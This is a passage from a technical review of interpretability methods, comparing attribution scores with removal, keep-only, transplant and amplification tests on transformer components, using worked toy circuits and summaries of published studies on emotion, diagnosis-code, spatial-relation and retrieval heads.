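Z passes the amplification test although it plays no part in the mechanism. Adding 4 to its output raises the score because its output weights point the right way. A pass shows that a route exists from those outputs to the endpoint, but not that the model uses it. Z would have failed if the test had multiplied the outputs instead of adding to them, because Z's output is 0 and any multiple of 0 is 0.

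A set can also pass the keep-only test but fail a transplant. Suppose another neuron cancels any toxicity signal in polite text and is inactive otherwise. The keep-only test ablates that neuron, so E and L keep the full contrast. In a transplant into a polite, harmless prompt, the neuron is active and cancels what E and L write.

With matched prompts, the keep-only and transplant tests can both combine the set from a toxic run with the rest from a harmless one, but they differ in which components recompute. In the keep-only test, one runs the model on the toxic prompt and replaces every write outside the set with the write from the harmless partner, so the set's members compute new writes from a mostly harmless stream. In the transplant, one runs the model on the harmless partner and copies in the set's writes from an intact toxic run, so the other components react to those writes.

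### Transplants find a cross-section

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the difference with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer fires when both words are present at that position and raises the score of "Prize". The recipient prompt has two random words in place of "Nobel Peace".

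Copying only the neuron's output into the recipient run restores "Prize", but copying only the head's output does nothing because "Peace" is still missing. Transplanting one component at a time therefore finds the neuron and misses the head, although the model needs both. Heimersheim and Nanda conclude that a successful transplant identifies a cross-section of a circuit, a set of points that together carry all the relevant information. In their example, restoring two connections is enough to bring back the answer, but a keep-only test has to leave three intact.

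Transplants also can't reveal components that do the same thing on both inputs. For example, copying activations between a prompt that asks which country Angela Merkel leads and one that asks which country Joe Biden leads can reveal components that distinguish the two politicians, but not components that encode that the answer should be a country. Those components are already active in the recipient run, whereas a keep-only test may ablate them.

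For a probe, part of a transplant's result follows from the attribution scores. Let $s^+$ be the probe score on a toxic prompt, $s^-$ the score on its harmless partner, and $s_S$ the score on the harmless prompt after copying in the writes of set $S$. The share restored is

$$t(S) = \frac{s_S - s^-}{s^+ - s^-}$$

which has the same form as faithfulness. As with ablation, the change in the score has a direct part and an indirect part. The direct part is the difference in the set's attribution scores between the two prompts, which is already known. Any new information comes from other components' reactions to the copied writes, so the test is more useful for components several layers before the probe than for those just before it.

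Transplants can produce both false negatives and false positives. A copied value may not fit its new context, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, so a transplant can fail even when the value carries the right information. A transplant can also seem to work because it damages the recipient run. The model usually favors that run's original answer strongly, so anything that makes it less certain narrows the gap between the two answers and looks like partial restoration. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends combining transplants with ablations, new families of prompts and transplants of unrelated activations.

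#### Heads for abstract patterns

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) uses transplants to study how Llama-3-70B continues patterns of arbitrary words. Given two complete examples of the pattern ABA or ABB, the model finishes a third correctly 95% of the time. The paper proposes that early heads represent each word by its role in the pattern (A or B), middle heads predict which role comes next, and late heads retrieve the word with that role.

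For the early and middle heads, they designed pairs of prompts in which the same word has different roles. Shortened to one complete example, such a pair might be:

- "cat dog cat, red blue", which follows ABA, so the next word is "red"
- "dog cat cat, blue red", which follows ABB, so the next word is again "red"

If a head's output carries the role, copying it from the second run into the first should make the model apply ABB to "red blue" and answer "blue". Since "blue" is not the right answer to either prompt, a head could not produce it just by carrying the answer over. The test for late heads used pairs of prompts with the same rule, but with the two words in the last example swapped.

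Yang and colleagues call the heads with high scores causally sufficient, meaning that changing their outputs changes the model's responses predictably. That is a fair description of a transplant. They later conclude, more broadly, that all three kinds of head are sufficient and necessary for the task. By their own account, however, the late heads have no role to look up unless the earlier heads supply one. Each kind passed a transplant test, but none could be expected to pass a keep-only test without the other two. Yang and colleagues did not test whether all three kinds together would pass a keep-only test.

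Their evidence for necessity is better. They ablated heads in order of transplant score, starting with the highest, on 20 prompts not used in the ranking. For each kind of head, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they ablated the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers, they had to remove almost every head to get the same result.

#### Heads for diagnosis codes

Saha Roy (2026), in *Characterize Then Distill*, measured removal and transplant effects for the same sets of heads. The model, Qwen3-14B, reads a hospital discharge summary and chooses diagnosis codes from a list of 5,651. It writes each code one character at a time, starting with a letter for a broad clinical area. Each character is a single token, so every choice has a measurable margin, which is the model's preference for the character it wrote over all the alternatives.

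Saha Roy ranked the model's 1,600 heads separately for three kinds of choice: the first letter, later characters, and the character that separates a code from a similar one mentioned earlier. The ranking subtracts each head's effect at places in the text where the model makes no coding decision. Without this correction, hundreds of heads seemed to matter even there. For the transplant, Saha Roy copied the heads' outputs into a run on another patient's summary, at a point where the model had made a different choice of the same kind. A score of 1 means the set restores as much of the original choice as copying all 1,600 heads does.

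| Top-ranked heads | First letter: removed / restored | Later characters: removed / restored | Similar codes: removed / restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.24 / 0.16 | 0.41 / 0.24 | 0.26 / 0.05 |
| 8 | 0.62 / 0.67 | 0.78 / 0.48 | 0.63 / 0.69 |
| 40 | 1.24 / 0.86 | 1.61 / 0.79 | 0.86 / 0.85 |

A removal figure above 1 means that removal made a different character more likely than the original one. Random sets of 8 heads scored between 0.00 and 0.01 on both tests, so general disruption does not explain the results. For the first letter, the transplants also had to overcome the second patient's summary, which favoured a different letter by a median of 8.7 nats, or odds of about 6,000 to 1.

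The two tests can still give different results. For choices between similar codes, removing the top three heads reduced the margin by 26%, but transplanting them into another context restored only 5%.

Even the eight heads that restored 0.67 of the first-letter choice are not known to be sufficient in the strict sense, because they computed their outputs in a run where every other head had processed the first patient's summary. Some of them attend to lines of the code list in the chosen clinical area, and others attend to the reasoning the model has already written. In 36% of cases, Saha Roy could get the model to name the right first letter earlier in that reasoning, a median of seven tokens before it wrote the letter. A different set of heads, mostly in the middle layers, made this possible, and its top eight included none of the eight in the table. The head that ranks first for all three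 kinds of choice is in the model's final layer, where a transplant can carry over a nearly finished answer.

These results explain the model's choices, which were often wrong. Its codes for the summaries used in the analysis had an F1 score of 0.168 (1 is perfect agreement) against human coders' codes.

### Amplifying an emotion

Wang and colleagues test sufficiency by amplification in their study of emotions. They wrote 160 everyday scenarios without using emotion words, each with a good, a neutral and a bad outcome. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct replied to each of the 480 texts under six instructions, such as "Always reply in anger". They subtracted the mean activation over the six replies from each reply's activation, which removed what the event contributed. They then averaged the results over all events to get one direction per emotion at each attention and MLP sublayer.

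They ranked neurons by activation multiplied by alignment with the direction, and heads by the immediate effect of zeroing them. They then tested both rankings on 480 new texts, using the sum of the emotion scores at the last token over all 28 layers as the outcome. This sum can count one neuron's write many times, because the write stays in the residual stream and the directions in later layers are nearly parallel. It therefore favours neurons in earlier layers.

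#### The removal curves

Zeroing the top two neurons in every layer sharply reduced the score, and zeroing four reduced it further. The curve soon flattened after that, although the test went up to 128 neurons per layer. Removing up to eight heads per layer produced a similar curve. Removing random neurons or heads had almost no effect, averaged over ten seeds. Wang and colleagues conclude that a few neurons and heads dominate the expression of emotion.

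The flat part of the curve doesn't show how much of the score remains or where the remainder comes from. The published results give the fall in the score but not its starting value, so the score could have dropped by 90% or only 20% before the curve flattened. If much of it remains, attention heads may supply it. The ablation affected neurons only at the last token, so heads could still copy emotional information from earlier tokens, including the instruction itself. Other components may also have compensated for the loss. Ablating neurons and heads together would have tested whether heads supply the remainder.

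A good ranking should also produce a curve of this shape. If components contribute independently, removing them in order from largest contribution to smallest has less effect at each step. Early steepness therefore shows that the ranking puts strong components first, but not that these components account for most of the effect.

The same experiments on a second model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, gave a less tidy picture. The table averages the published results over the six emotions.

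| Components per layer | Fall after zeroing top-ranked | Fall after zeroing random | Rise after injecting into top-ranked | Rise after injecting into random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 neurons | 214 | 0.4 | 81 | 0.1 |
| 128 neurons | 632 | 10 | 235 | 2 |
| 512 neurons | 807 | 42 | 278 | 8 |
| 1 head | 107 | 129 | 43 | 1 |
| 8 heads | 512 | 323 | 165 | 22 |

The neuron curve did not flatten, although Wang and colleagues describe this result as the same pattern. Four neurons per layer produced only about a quarter of the fall that 512 did. The chosen neurons were still far more important than random ones.

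For five of the six emotions, zeroing one random head per layer lowered the score more than zeroing the top-ranked head in each layer. With eight heads per layer, zeroing random heads did 63% as much damage as zeroing the chosen ones. Zeroing heads in every layer probably disrupts this model whichever heads are picked. Injection, by contrast, clearly separated chosen heads from random ones, by 43 to 1 with one head per layer. With one head per layer, then, the chosen heads pass the amplification test but fail a removal test that compares them with random heads.

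#### What the injection adds

For the injection, Wang and colleagues dropped the emotion instruction from the prompt. They then added to each chosen neuron's activation $g_j$ the amount

$$\delta_j = \operatorname{mean}^{\text{emotion}}(g_j) - \operatorname{mean}^{\text{all six}}(g_j)$$

so a neuron received the extra activation that it typically shows when the model follows that emotion's instruction. They did the same for heads. Emotion scores rose steeply with the first few components and then levelled off, which led them to call the components "not only necessary but also sufficient".

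Some of that rise follows from arithmetic. At its own layer, the injection directly changes the score by

$$\sum_{j \in S} \delta_j\,(d \cdot u_j)$$

This is the chosen neurons' contribution to the contrast between one emotion and the average of all six. One could calculate it from the original recordings without another experiment. It could be small, because the ranking used raw contributions, and a neuron that fires equally for every emotion has a $\delta_j$ of zero. The steep rise therefore suggests that many top-ranked neurons do distinguish between emotions. But the word "sufficient" suggests that the result adds more to what the attribution scores already imply than it does.

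The injection also does not show that these components can produce an emotion on their own. Wang and colleagues measured $\delta$ while the model was following instructions such as "Always reply in anger". Earlier components had processed the instruction and driven the chosen neurons and heads to those activations. The injection supplies those activations directly, and the rest of the model then turns them into text. A keep-only test would instead leave the instruction in place, ablate everything outside the set and check whether the emotion direction still appeared.

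The effect on the model's writing was nevertheless strong. For each emotion, the researchers assembled a circuit of about 560 neurons and heads, taking more from sublayers that had more influence on the final emotion direction. They injected the same signals into this circuit, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether the replies had the intended emotional style.

| Method, Llama-3.2-3B | Replies with the intended emotion |
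|---|---|
| Injection into the circuit | 99.65% |
| Explicit instruction | 98.96% |
| Steering with the emotion direction | 91.22% |

Steering here means adding the emotion direction to the residual stream in layers 11 to 20. It failed on 253 of 2,880 replies, and 155 of those failures were on surprise. On the other five emotions, steering succeeded 95.9% of the time and the circuit 99.6%. The circuit's advantage is real, but much of it comes from surprise, and the two methods also differ in which layers they change and how strongly. In Qwen, injection at double strength succeeded 66% of the time, compared with about 33% for steering and 92% for an explicit instruction. The injection worked on every reply for disgust but on only 18% of replies for anger.

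So the chosen components are a good place to intervene, at least in Llama. The random controls covered only emotion scores, so the accuracy figures don't show how well a random set of 560 components would have controlled the text.

#### Steering and scaling chosen components

A 2026 workshop paper, *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, measures how many components one has to steer to make a model refuse requests. Across four models, steering 28–48% of the upstream components reproduced 88–101% of the full steering effect. Steering only the remaining components largely failed to cause refusals. As with the emotion circuits, these results show where intervening is enough to produce the behavior. They do not show that the selected components could generate the refusal signal, because the experimenters supply it.

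Scaling is a more conservative kind of amplification because it multiplies what a component already writes on the current input. *From Concepts to Components* ranks attention heads by the average cosine similarity between their writes and a concept vector, then multiplies the writes of the top few by a single number.

For reasoning, the concept vector came from 100 prompts in GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, and the set consisted of the five top-ranked heads. Multiplying their writes by 1.4 raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 84.61% to 85.44%. A factor of 1.2 raised Gemma-7B's accuracy from 54.36% to 56.71%. On the test's 1,319 questions, these gains are about 11 and 31 more correct answers. The first gain could easily be chance, especially because a grid search picked the factors and the 100 prompts came from the same test. Even if both gains are real, they don't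 show that five heads can reason without the rest of the model.

The image results are stronger but concern suppression. In a vision transformer that sorts pictures into ImageNet categories, the concept vector for a label was the label's output vector, and each set had three heads. As the multiplier went from 1 down to −1, accuracy on the chosen label fell rapidly to 0%, while recognition of other labels mostly survived. A multiplier of 0 is a removal test, but a negative multiplier makes the heads write the opposite of their usual output and push against the label, so a failure there does not prove that the model needs them.

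### Necessary heads that fail on their own

*Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (Stöhr, Kniesel and Ropinski, 2026) applies all four tests to heads from one ranking, in three models that process both images and text (Ministral3-3B, Gemma3-4B and InternVL3.5-4B). Each model saw a picture of two objects and answered a question such as whether one was left or right of the other. The target was the logit difference between the two answers, not a probe score.

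They first paired each picture with a version in which the objects' positions were swapped, and asked the model the same question about both. They then copied one head's output at a time from the original picture's run into the other run, and ranked heads by how much of the original answer this restored. They used only pairs where the model had answered correctly for both pictures, since there is no difference to restore if it gives the same answer to both.

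Next, they took the top-ranked heads in each model's language decoder and measured faithfulness after ablating them and after keeping only them. Ablating 7 of Ministral's 832 decoder heads left less than 10% of the effect. Across 12 datasets, the median number of heads needed to get below 10% was 1 of 272 in Gemma and 12 of 1,152 in InternVL.

The keep-only test gave nearly the opposite result. Faithfulness was zero for most set sizes and exceeded 0.5 only when 71% to 100% of the heads were kept. The mismatch was clearest in Gemma. Transplanting its top head fully restored the original answer, and ablating that head left less than 10% of the effect on most datasets, but its keep-only scores stayed at zero until the set included nearly all the heads.

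Stöhr and colleagues conclude that there is no small self-contained circuit and that the computation is spread across the model. The first conclusion is well supported for their ranking, but the second is less certain. Both pictures in a pair come with the same question, so heads that process the question get no score in the transplant ranking. The keep-only test then ablates those heads by replacing their outputs with one average for image tokens and another for text tokens, so an ablated head writes the same vector at every text token. With 825 of its 832 heads ablated this way, the model may no longer distinguish one question from another. Taking the replacement outputs from the swapped picture would leave the processing of the question mostly intact and focus the test on the spatial part of the computation.

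Low transplant scores for single heads can also be misleading. In the part of each model that processes the image, no head restored more than about 5% of the answer on left–right or above–below questions, but transplanting that part's entire output restored 98–100%. The information was spread too widely for any single head to carry much of it.

The paper steers with the small necessary sets even though they failed the keep-only tests. Its rationale is that the model's answer depends on these heads, so changing them should change the answer while leaving most of the model alone. A sufficient set would include at least 70% of the heads, and steering that many would be less efficient and probably harm other abilities.

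Their steering rule is itself an amplification test:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,\big((h - \mu) \cdot v\big)\,v$$

Here $h$ is a head's output, $\mu$ is its average, and $v$ is a unit vector pointing from the head's mean output for one answer to its mean output for the opposite answer. With $\alpha = 2.75$, the rule multiplies the component of $h - \mu$ along $v$ by 3.75.

On held-out pictures, this raised average accuracy by 6.5 percentage points in Ministral, 7.9 in Gemma and 1.4 in InternVL, which was already right 96.5% of the time. Steering the same number of random heads did not reproduce the gains. On general questions about images, average F1 scores fell by no more than 1.9 points in any model.

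The choice makes sense for controlling a model, where a few influential heads are more useful than a complete mechanism. The gains still depend on the rest of the model. The rule hardly changes a head's output if it is close to its average, and if the output pushes the model towards the wrong answer, the rule strengthens the mistake.

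## Why components with high attribution scores fail the tests

A component can write strongly along a concept direction and still fail the removal test, the keep-only test or both. Ranking components by attribution score can go wrong in at least five ways, and each needs a different check.

### Components that supply the input

The attribution score counts only what a component itself writes along the direction. A component that supplies another's input gets no credit.

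In the earlier example, A writes 6, B writes 3, and C writes 1 plus half of any shortfall in A's write. Now add a component E, which writes nothing along the concept direction. A reads E's output and writes 0 without it. The intact model still has a class contrast of 10, and the attribution scores of A, B, C and E are 6, 3, 1 and 0.

A and B hold 90% of the attribution. But a test that keeps only A and B ablates E, so A writes nothing and only B's 3 points remain. Faithfulness is 0.3, compared with 0.9 in the earlier example without E. Removing E alone lowers the total from 10 points to 7, because A drops to 0 and C rises to 4. Removing A alone also lowers the total to 7, although A's attribution score is 6 and E's is 0.

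The share that A and B keep on their own and the share left after removing them now add up to 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. Without E, they added up to 1.3, which indicated redundancy. A and C are as redundant as before, but A's dependence on E lowers the sum by 0.6, so the sum no longer shows the redundancy.

One way to find components like E is to ablate each component separately, measure the change at the probe, and look for components with large effects but small attribution scores. A check that takes less compute, and covers a whole set at once, is to repeat the keep-only test with the set's writes held at their values from the intact model. In the example, A and B then give 9 instead of 3. The difference of 6 measures how much the set depends on inputs from outside it, but doesn't identify which component supplies them.

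Saha Roy compared attribution scores with ablation effects in the model that assigns diagnosis codes. The attribution score was the dot product of a head's output with the direction that separates the chosen character from its rival. Across 1,959 choices between similar codes, the median rank correlation between the score and the effect of ablating the head was 0.40. The score ranked two final-layer heads correctly but was near zero for heads in the middle layers. One head in layer 30 scored 0.05, but ablating it had an effect of 0.27. This head attends to earlier mentions of the rival code, and blocking that attention removed its whole effect on the choice. It affects the choice mainly through later layers.

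Saha Roy also used a gradient-based estimate, which should follow a head's influence through later components, but a programming error cut every path through later attention layers. In a small sample of ten decisions from one patient's summary, the faulty estimate had a correlation of 0.36 with exact ablation, and the corrected one had a correlation of 0.84. The 20 heads that the faulty estimate ranked highest accounted for 48% of the effect of the true top 20, compared with 92% for the corrected estimate.

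### Large writes that cancel

Suppose a head P writes 20 along the direction, a later head Q writes −0.95 times whatever P wrote, and a third head R writes 9. The class contrast is 20 − 19 + 9 = 10. P has the highest score, but removing it lowers the contrast by only 1, because Q's output along the direction also drops to zero. Removing R lowers it by 9. Keeping only P gives a contrast of 20, or a faithfulness of 2.

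If Q instead wrote −19 regardless of P, removing P would take the contrast from 10 to −10. The attribution scores would be the same, so we can't tell the two cases apart from the scores alone.

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found real heads like Q in a four-layer transformer. These heads consistently remove what earlier heads wrote, apparently to free up space in the residual stream. Direct logit attribution is then misleading because it counts the first write as a contribution, even though the later write serves only to erase it.

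A simple warning sign is the ratio

$$\frac{\sum_c |\Delta_c|}{\left|\sum_c \Delta_c\right|}$$

where $\Delta_c$ is component $c$'s contribution to the class contrast. The ratio is 1 if nothing cancels and 4.8 in the example. When it is high, a component's score is a poor guide to its share of the effect. Ablating P and recalculating Q's score then shows whether Q was erasing P's write or opposing it independently.

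Opposing writes may also explain a result from Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026). They studied a classifier that detects prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in text to hijack a language model. Some heads push towards "injection" and others towards "benign". The researchers selected six heads at a time using three scores, including the plain dot product with the output direction. The classifier's F1 score was about 0.91, and removing any of these sets lowered it by only 0.007 to 0.015.

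In one case, the classifier missed 257 more attacks out of roughly 10,000 but correctly passed 50 more benign prompts. A small shift towards "benign" on every prompt would produce this pattern. Bouger and colleagues suggest that the remaining heads compensate. Their results don't distinguish between these explanations, and they report no ablation of random heads for comparison.

A component's scores can also cancel across inputs. One head in the classifier's last layer was the strongest push towards "injection" on some correctly passed prompts and the strongest push towards "benign" on others. Its average score could be near zero even though it matters on both groups, so the spread of a component's scores is worth checking as well as the mean.

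Some attribution scores miss components that work against the answer. For example, *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) passes credit backwards from the answer's logit, and acknowledges that this misses heads that suppress the answer.

### Normalisation and other nonlinear steps

Most transformers divide the residual stream by a measure of its size before a sublayer or the output layer reads it. Removing a large write changes this divisor and so rescales everything that remains.

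Let $r$ be the stream, $\sigma$ its scale in the intact model and $\sigma'$ its scale after removing the write $w_c$. Leaving out learned constants and the subtraction of the mean, the score of a probe on the normalised stream falls by

$$\frac{d \cdot r}{\sigma} - \frac{d \cdot (r - w_c)}{\sigma'} = \frac{d \cdot w_c}{\sigma} + d \cdot (r - w_c)\left(\frac{1}{\sigma} - \frac{1}{\sigma'}\right)$$

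The attribution score is only the first term. Suppose $d \cdot r$ is 10 and $\sigma$ is 2, so the probe score is 5. A component that writes 6 along the direction gets an attribution of 3, or 60% of the score. If removing it halves $\sigma$ to 1, the remaining 4 is divided by 1 instead of 2, and the score falls only from 5 to 4.

In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured this error for every attention head in GPT-2 Small. They compared direct logit attribution with the true direct effect, which they got by subtracting a head's output from the final stream and recalculating the scale. On 1,000 texts, the average error was 49% of the average effect. They also fine-tuned a version of the model that divides by a constant instead and predicts nearly as well. Its error was zero, because the two quantities are equal by definition when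 the scale is constant.

The 49% is for a single token's logit. It may be smaller for the difference between two logits, because anything they share cancels before the change of scale can magnify it.

A probe on the raw stream avoids the final division, but the sublayers between a component and the probe still read a rescaled stream, so removing one large write changes the input to all of them. Rescaling affects the keep-only test more than the removal test, especially with zero ablation, because the keep-only test deletes most of the stream. The divisor then shrinks, which makes the surviving writes larger in the input to every later component.

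Attention adds another nonlinearity. A head's attention weights sum to 1, so if removing a component's write lowers the head's attention to one token, the head attends more to other tokens and writes something different.

One can measure how much of an ablation's effect is due to normalisation by running the ablation twice, once as usual and once with every normalisation divisor fixed at its value in the intact model. The difference between the two results is the effect of rescaling.

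### Flat and curved responses

A gradient-based estimate uses the slope at the component's current output, so it is reliable only if the response is close to a straight line over the whole change. This limitation affects only rankings that use such estimates, because the dot product $d \cdot w_c$ involves no gradient.

In the examples below, a later neuron reads a value $x$ from a head and writes along the concept direction.

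| What the neuron writes | Change in $x$ | Estimated effect | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$, but never more than 4 | 10 to 0 | 0 | −4 |
| Any excess of $x$ over 8 | 10 to 0 | −10 | −2 |
| Any excess of $x$ over 8 | 7 to 10 | 0 | +2 |

In the top row, the neuron has reached its ceiling, so the slope is zero and the head seems irrelevant. In the middle row, the slope is 1 at the starting point but drops to 0 once $x$ falls below 8, so the estimate is five times too large. In the bottom row, a transplant pushes an inactive neuron over its threshold, an effect that can't be predicted from the slope at 7. Attention has flat regions too. When a head already gives one token nearly all its attention, small changes barely affect the weights, although a large change could redirect them.

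Baroni and colleagues found that gradient estimates were not significantly more accurate in their models without normalisation, which many researchers had expected to be a major source of these errors.

A common remedy is to average the gradient over several steps between the original value and its replacement, but the evidence for this is mixed. It was the best method overall in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, but Saha Roy found that it lowered the correlation with exact ablation from 0.84 to 0.63. Saha Roy suspects that changing every layer at once produced activations unlike any the model normally has. A direct check is to scale a component's write down to 75%, 50%, 25% and 0% and plot the probe score. If the points lie on a straight line, the gradient can be trusted for that component.

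A low rank correlation with ablation can exaggerate the problem, because a removal test depends on whether the top of the list is right. The estimate with a correlation of 0.84 had a rank correlation of only 0.51, even though 16 of its top 20 heads were in the true top 20. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* reports a similar pattern when comparing its own scores with activation patching in Llama-3.1-8B. The rank correlation was 0.39 over all 1,024 heads, but 0.905 among the heads with a real effect. About 900 heads had almost no effect, so their order was mostly noise.

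### The best components and the best set

Even perfectly measured individual effects may not identify the best set. This table shows every pair in the example with A, B, C and E.

| Pair | Contrast if only this pair runs | Contrast lost by removing this pair |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 3 | 6 |
| A, C | 4 | 7 |
| A, E | 6 | 3 |
| B, C | 7 | 4 |
| B, E | 3 | 6 |
| C, E | 4 | 7 |

A and B have the highest attribution scores, but they tie for the worst pair to keep and are not the best pair to remove. B and C are the best pair to keep, because C writes 4 when A is missing.

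The best three components to keep are A, B and E, which give a contrast of 9, and this set does not contain the best pair. A greedy search would miss this set. It would start with C, for a contrast of 4, and then add B to reach 7. Adding either A or E next would not improve the result, because each helps only when the other is also kept.

Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, found that changing two attention heads together in GPT-2 Small often had a larger or smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects. They studied gender bias with prompts such as "The technician told the customer that she". They replaced the attention weights of chosen heads with the weights from the same prompt ending in "he", and measured how far this moved the model away from the stereotyped continuation.

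Choosing the heads with the largest individual effects nevertheless worked fairly well in GPT-2. In the three models small enough for a greedy search to finish, the sets chosen this way had 86% to 99% of the effect of greedy sets of the same size. In Llama-3.2-1B, it was much less reliable. On one dataset, the effect fell from 0.45 to 0.37 as the set grew from 10% to 40% of the heads. On another, the top 10% had less effect than the best of 1,000 random sets (0.28 against 0.32).

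### When attribution predicts the result

*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, an October 2026 paper by Jipeng Li, Pramod Khargonekar and Yanning Shen, states conditions under which attribution scores predict the results of two tests. The effect to explain, $\Delta$, is the shift in the model's preference between two answer words when one of the prompt's two symbols appears 150 times instead of 50. $\Delta$ is a difference in logits but has the same form as a class contrast at a probe.

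For a set of heads $S$, Li, Khargonekar and Shen define

$$\text{removal}(S) = 1 - \frac{|\Delta_{-S}|}{|\Delta|}, \qquad \text{recovery}(S) = 1 - \frac{|\Delta - \Gamma(S)|}{|\Delta|}$$

Here $\Delta_{-S}$ is the effect that remains after zeroing the heads' writes. $\Gamma(S)$ is the shift in the model's preference when the heads' writes on prompts with one count are replaced with their average on prompts with the other count. This transplant is done in both directions, and the two recovery scores are averaged. A perfect score is 1 on either measure. Both penalise overshooting, so a removal that reverses the effect scores lower than a removal that eliminates it.

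Let $T(S)$ be the sum of the heads' attribution contrasts. The bound is

$$\left|\,\text{score}(S) - \left(1 - \frac{|\Delta - T(S)|}{|\Delta|}\right)\right| \le \frac{\varepsilon(S)}{|\Delta|}$$

where the score can be removal or recovery, and $\varepsilon(S)$ is the interaction error. This is an upper limit on how far $T(S)$ can be from the change that the ablation or either transplant really produces. In words, a set is sure to do well on both tests if its summed attribution is close to the whole effect and the interaction error is small. A large $T(S)$ is not enough, because a set whose attribution is twice the effect has a predicted score of 0.

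For A and B in the example, $T(S)$ is 9 out of 10, so the predicted removal score is 0.9. Removing them lowers the result by only 6 points because C compensates. The error is therefore 3 and the true score is 0.6, exactly at the limit of the bound.

The bound doesn't show that interaction errors are small in practice; Li, Khargonekar and Shen assume this separately. The bound is most useful for separating two reasons for failure: the set may hold too much or too little of the attribution, or other components may react. It also shows why weak effects are hard to predict. An error of 0.2 logits could change the score by 0.84 for the smallest effect they studied but by only 0.06 for the largest. The bound doesn't apply to the keep-only test, because the two tests it covers leave every other component running.

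#### Joint selection in Pythia-410M

Their selection method ranks all 384 heads by attribution and keeps the top 192, then tests each of these alone and keeps the best 48. It then scores heads together, building a set one head at a time by adding whichever head most improves the average of removal and recovery for the whole set. It stops when removal reaches 0.85 and recovery reaches 0.70, or when the set has 12 heads.

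The table compares these sets with the same number of heads chosen by attribution alone.

| Order of the symbols | $\Delta$ | Heads | Joint selection: removal / recovery | Attribution only: removal / recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counted symbol first | 0.239 | 1 | 0.906 / 0.974 | 0.920 / 0.960 |
| Counted symbol last | 1.965 | 12 | 0.655 / 0.759 | 0.704 / 0.648 |
| Alternating | 1.659 | 3 | 0.916 / 0.914 | 0.934 / 0.831 |
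| Random | 3.184 | about 7 | 0.866 / 0.823 | 0.895 / 0.716 |

Random heads from the same layers had removal scores of only 0.02 to 0.07, so the chosen heads clearly matter. When the counted symbol came last, however, 12 heads still fell well short of the removal threshold. The score rose from 0.598 with 8 heads to 0.655 with 12 and was still rising when the search ended, so the effect may involve more heads than the limit allowed.

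Attribution did better against joint selection than one might expect. Attribution alone gave better removal scores in all four orders, and joint selection gave better recovery scores. Both methods passed the two thresholds in the same three orders. The difference in recovery is partly due to the fact that attribution doesn't try to optimise it. Li, Khargonekar and Shen acknowledge that they did not compare greedy search with a simple ranking of single heads by the same combined score, so the benefit of searching jointly is still unknown.

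The greedy search was checked against every possible subset of some small pools of eight heads. Adding a head made the combined score worse in 17% to 31% of cases, but the greedy result was never more than 0.043 below the best available. But the search first discards the half of the heads with the lowest attribution, so it would probably never test a head like E.

The best set also depends on which test it has to pass. When the search used only the removal test, the sets it found averaged 0.89 on removal and 0.65 on recovery. When it used only the recovery test, they averaged 0.73 on removal and 0.90 on recovery.

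The chosen heads had some influence beyond the prompts used to find them. When the model read 16 short reports and judged which of two states had more reports supporting it, ablating eight heads selected on the symbol prompts lowered its accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 15.2 for heads selected on the reports and 0.8 for random heads. Heads transferred much less reliably between different orders of the symbols. With eight heads per set, recovery ranged from 0.89 to −0.84, where a negative value is worse than making no change. A high score may therefore be accurate for one kind of prompt but misleading for another.

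### High scores with no measurable effect

Saha Roy first tried to find the important heads with a score similar to a probe-based ranking. The score was the cosine similarity between a head's output and a direction built from the correct diagnosis codes, weighted by how concentrated the head's attention was. Two heads often appeared near the top, one of them in 42 of 100 patient summaries. When Saha Roy later ranked all 1,600 heads by their effect on the model's choice of a code's first letter, these two ranked 128th and 364th. Every head turned out to have a stable alignment with any fixed direction, much like the constant writes that add to a probe score without separating the classes, and Saha Roy abandoned the method.

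*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* gives a case closer to direct attribution. The model answers a question using one relevant passage in a long text. Some heads raise the logit of the right answer mainly by reading other parts of the text, and their direct contributions were as large as those of heads that read the relevant passage. Ablating the heads that read the passage made the answers much worse, but ablating the other heads did no more harm than ablating random ones. The paper uses this result to rebut the objection that removing any head with a large contribution must damage the answer. However, the answers were judged by their wording, so the logit may still have fallen without changing the words.

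*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) reports a null result in a very different model, Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells. The score was also different, rating each of the 324 heads by how well its attention weights matched known regulatory links between genes rather than by what the head writes. The outcome was how well the model could be used to predict which genes respond when researchers suppress another gene, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

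| Heads removed | Prediction score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.704 |
| Top 5 | 0.704 |
| Top 10 | 0.704 |
| Top 20 | 0.703 |
| Top 50 | 0.701 |
| 20 random heads | 0.697 |

Removing top-ranked heads caused no statistically significant loss, but removing random heads did. Kendiukhov concludes that the relevant computation is spread across the network. Checks confirmed that the ablations worked, and removing top-ranked heads changed the model's final output 23 times as much as removing random heads.

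A simpler explanation may be that some of the removed components come after the point where the score was measured. The intact score of 0.704 is the same as the score that Kendiukhov reports for predictions read from the attention weights of layer 13. If the ablation experiments also used that readout, heads in later layers could not have affected the score. This would explain why removing every head in layer 14, or the MLPs of layers 13 to 15, did not change it at all. The heads that best match known regulation also seem to be concentrated in late layers, while a random set would include many early ones. A head can strongly affect a model's output without coming before the point where the experimenter measures the effect. The same mistake is possible with a probe in a middle layer.

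### Scores that predict ablations

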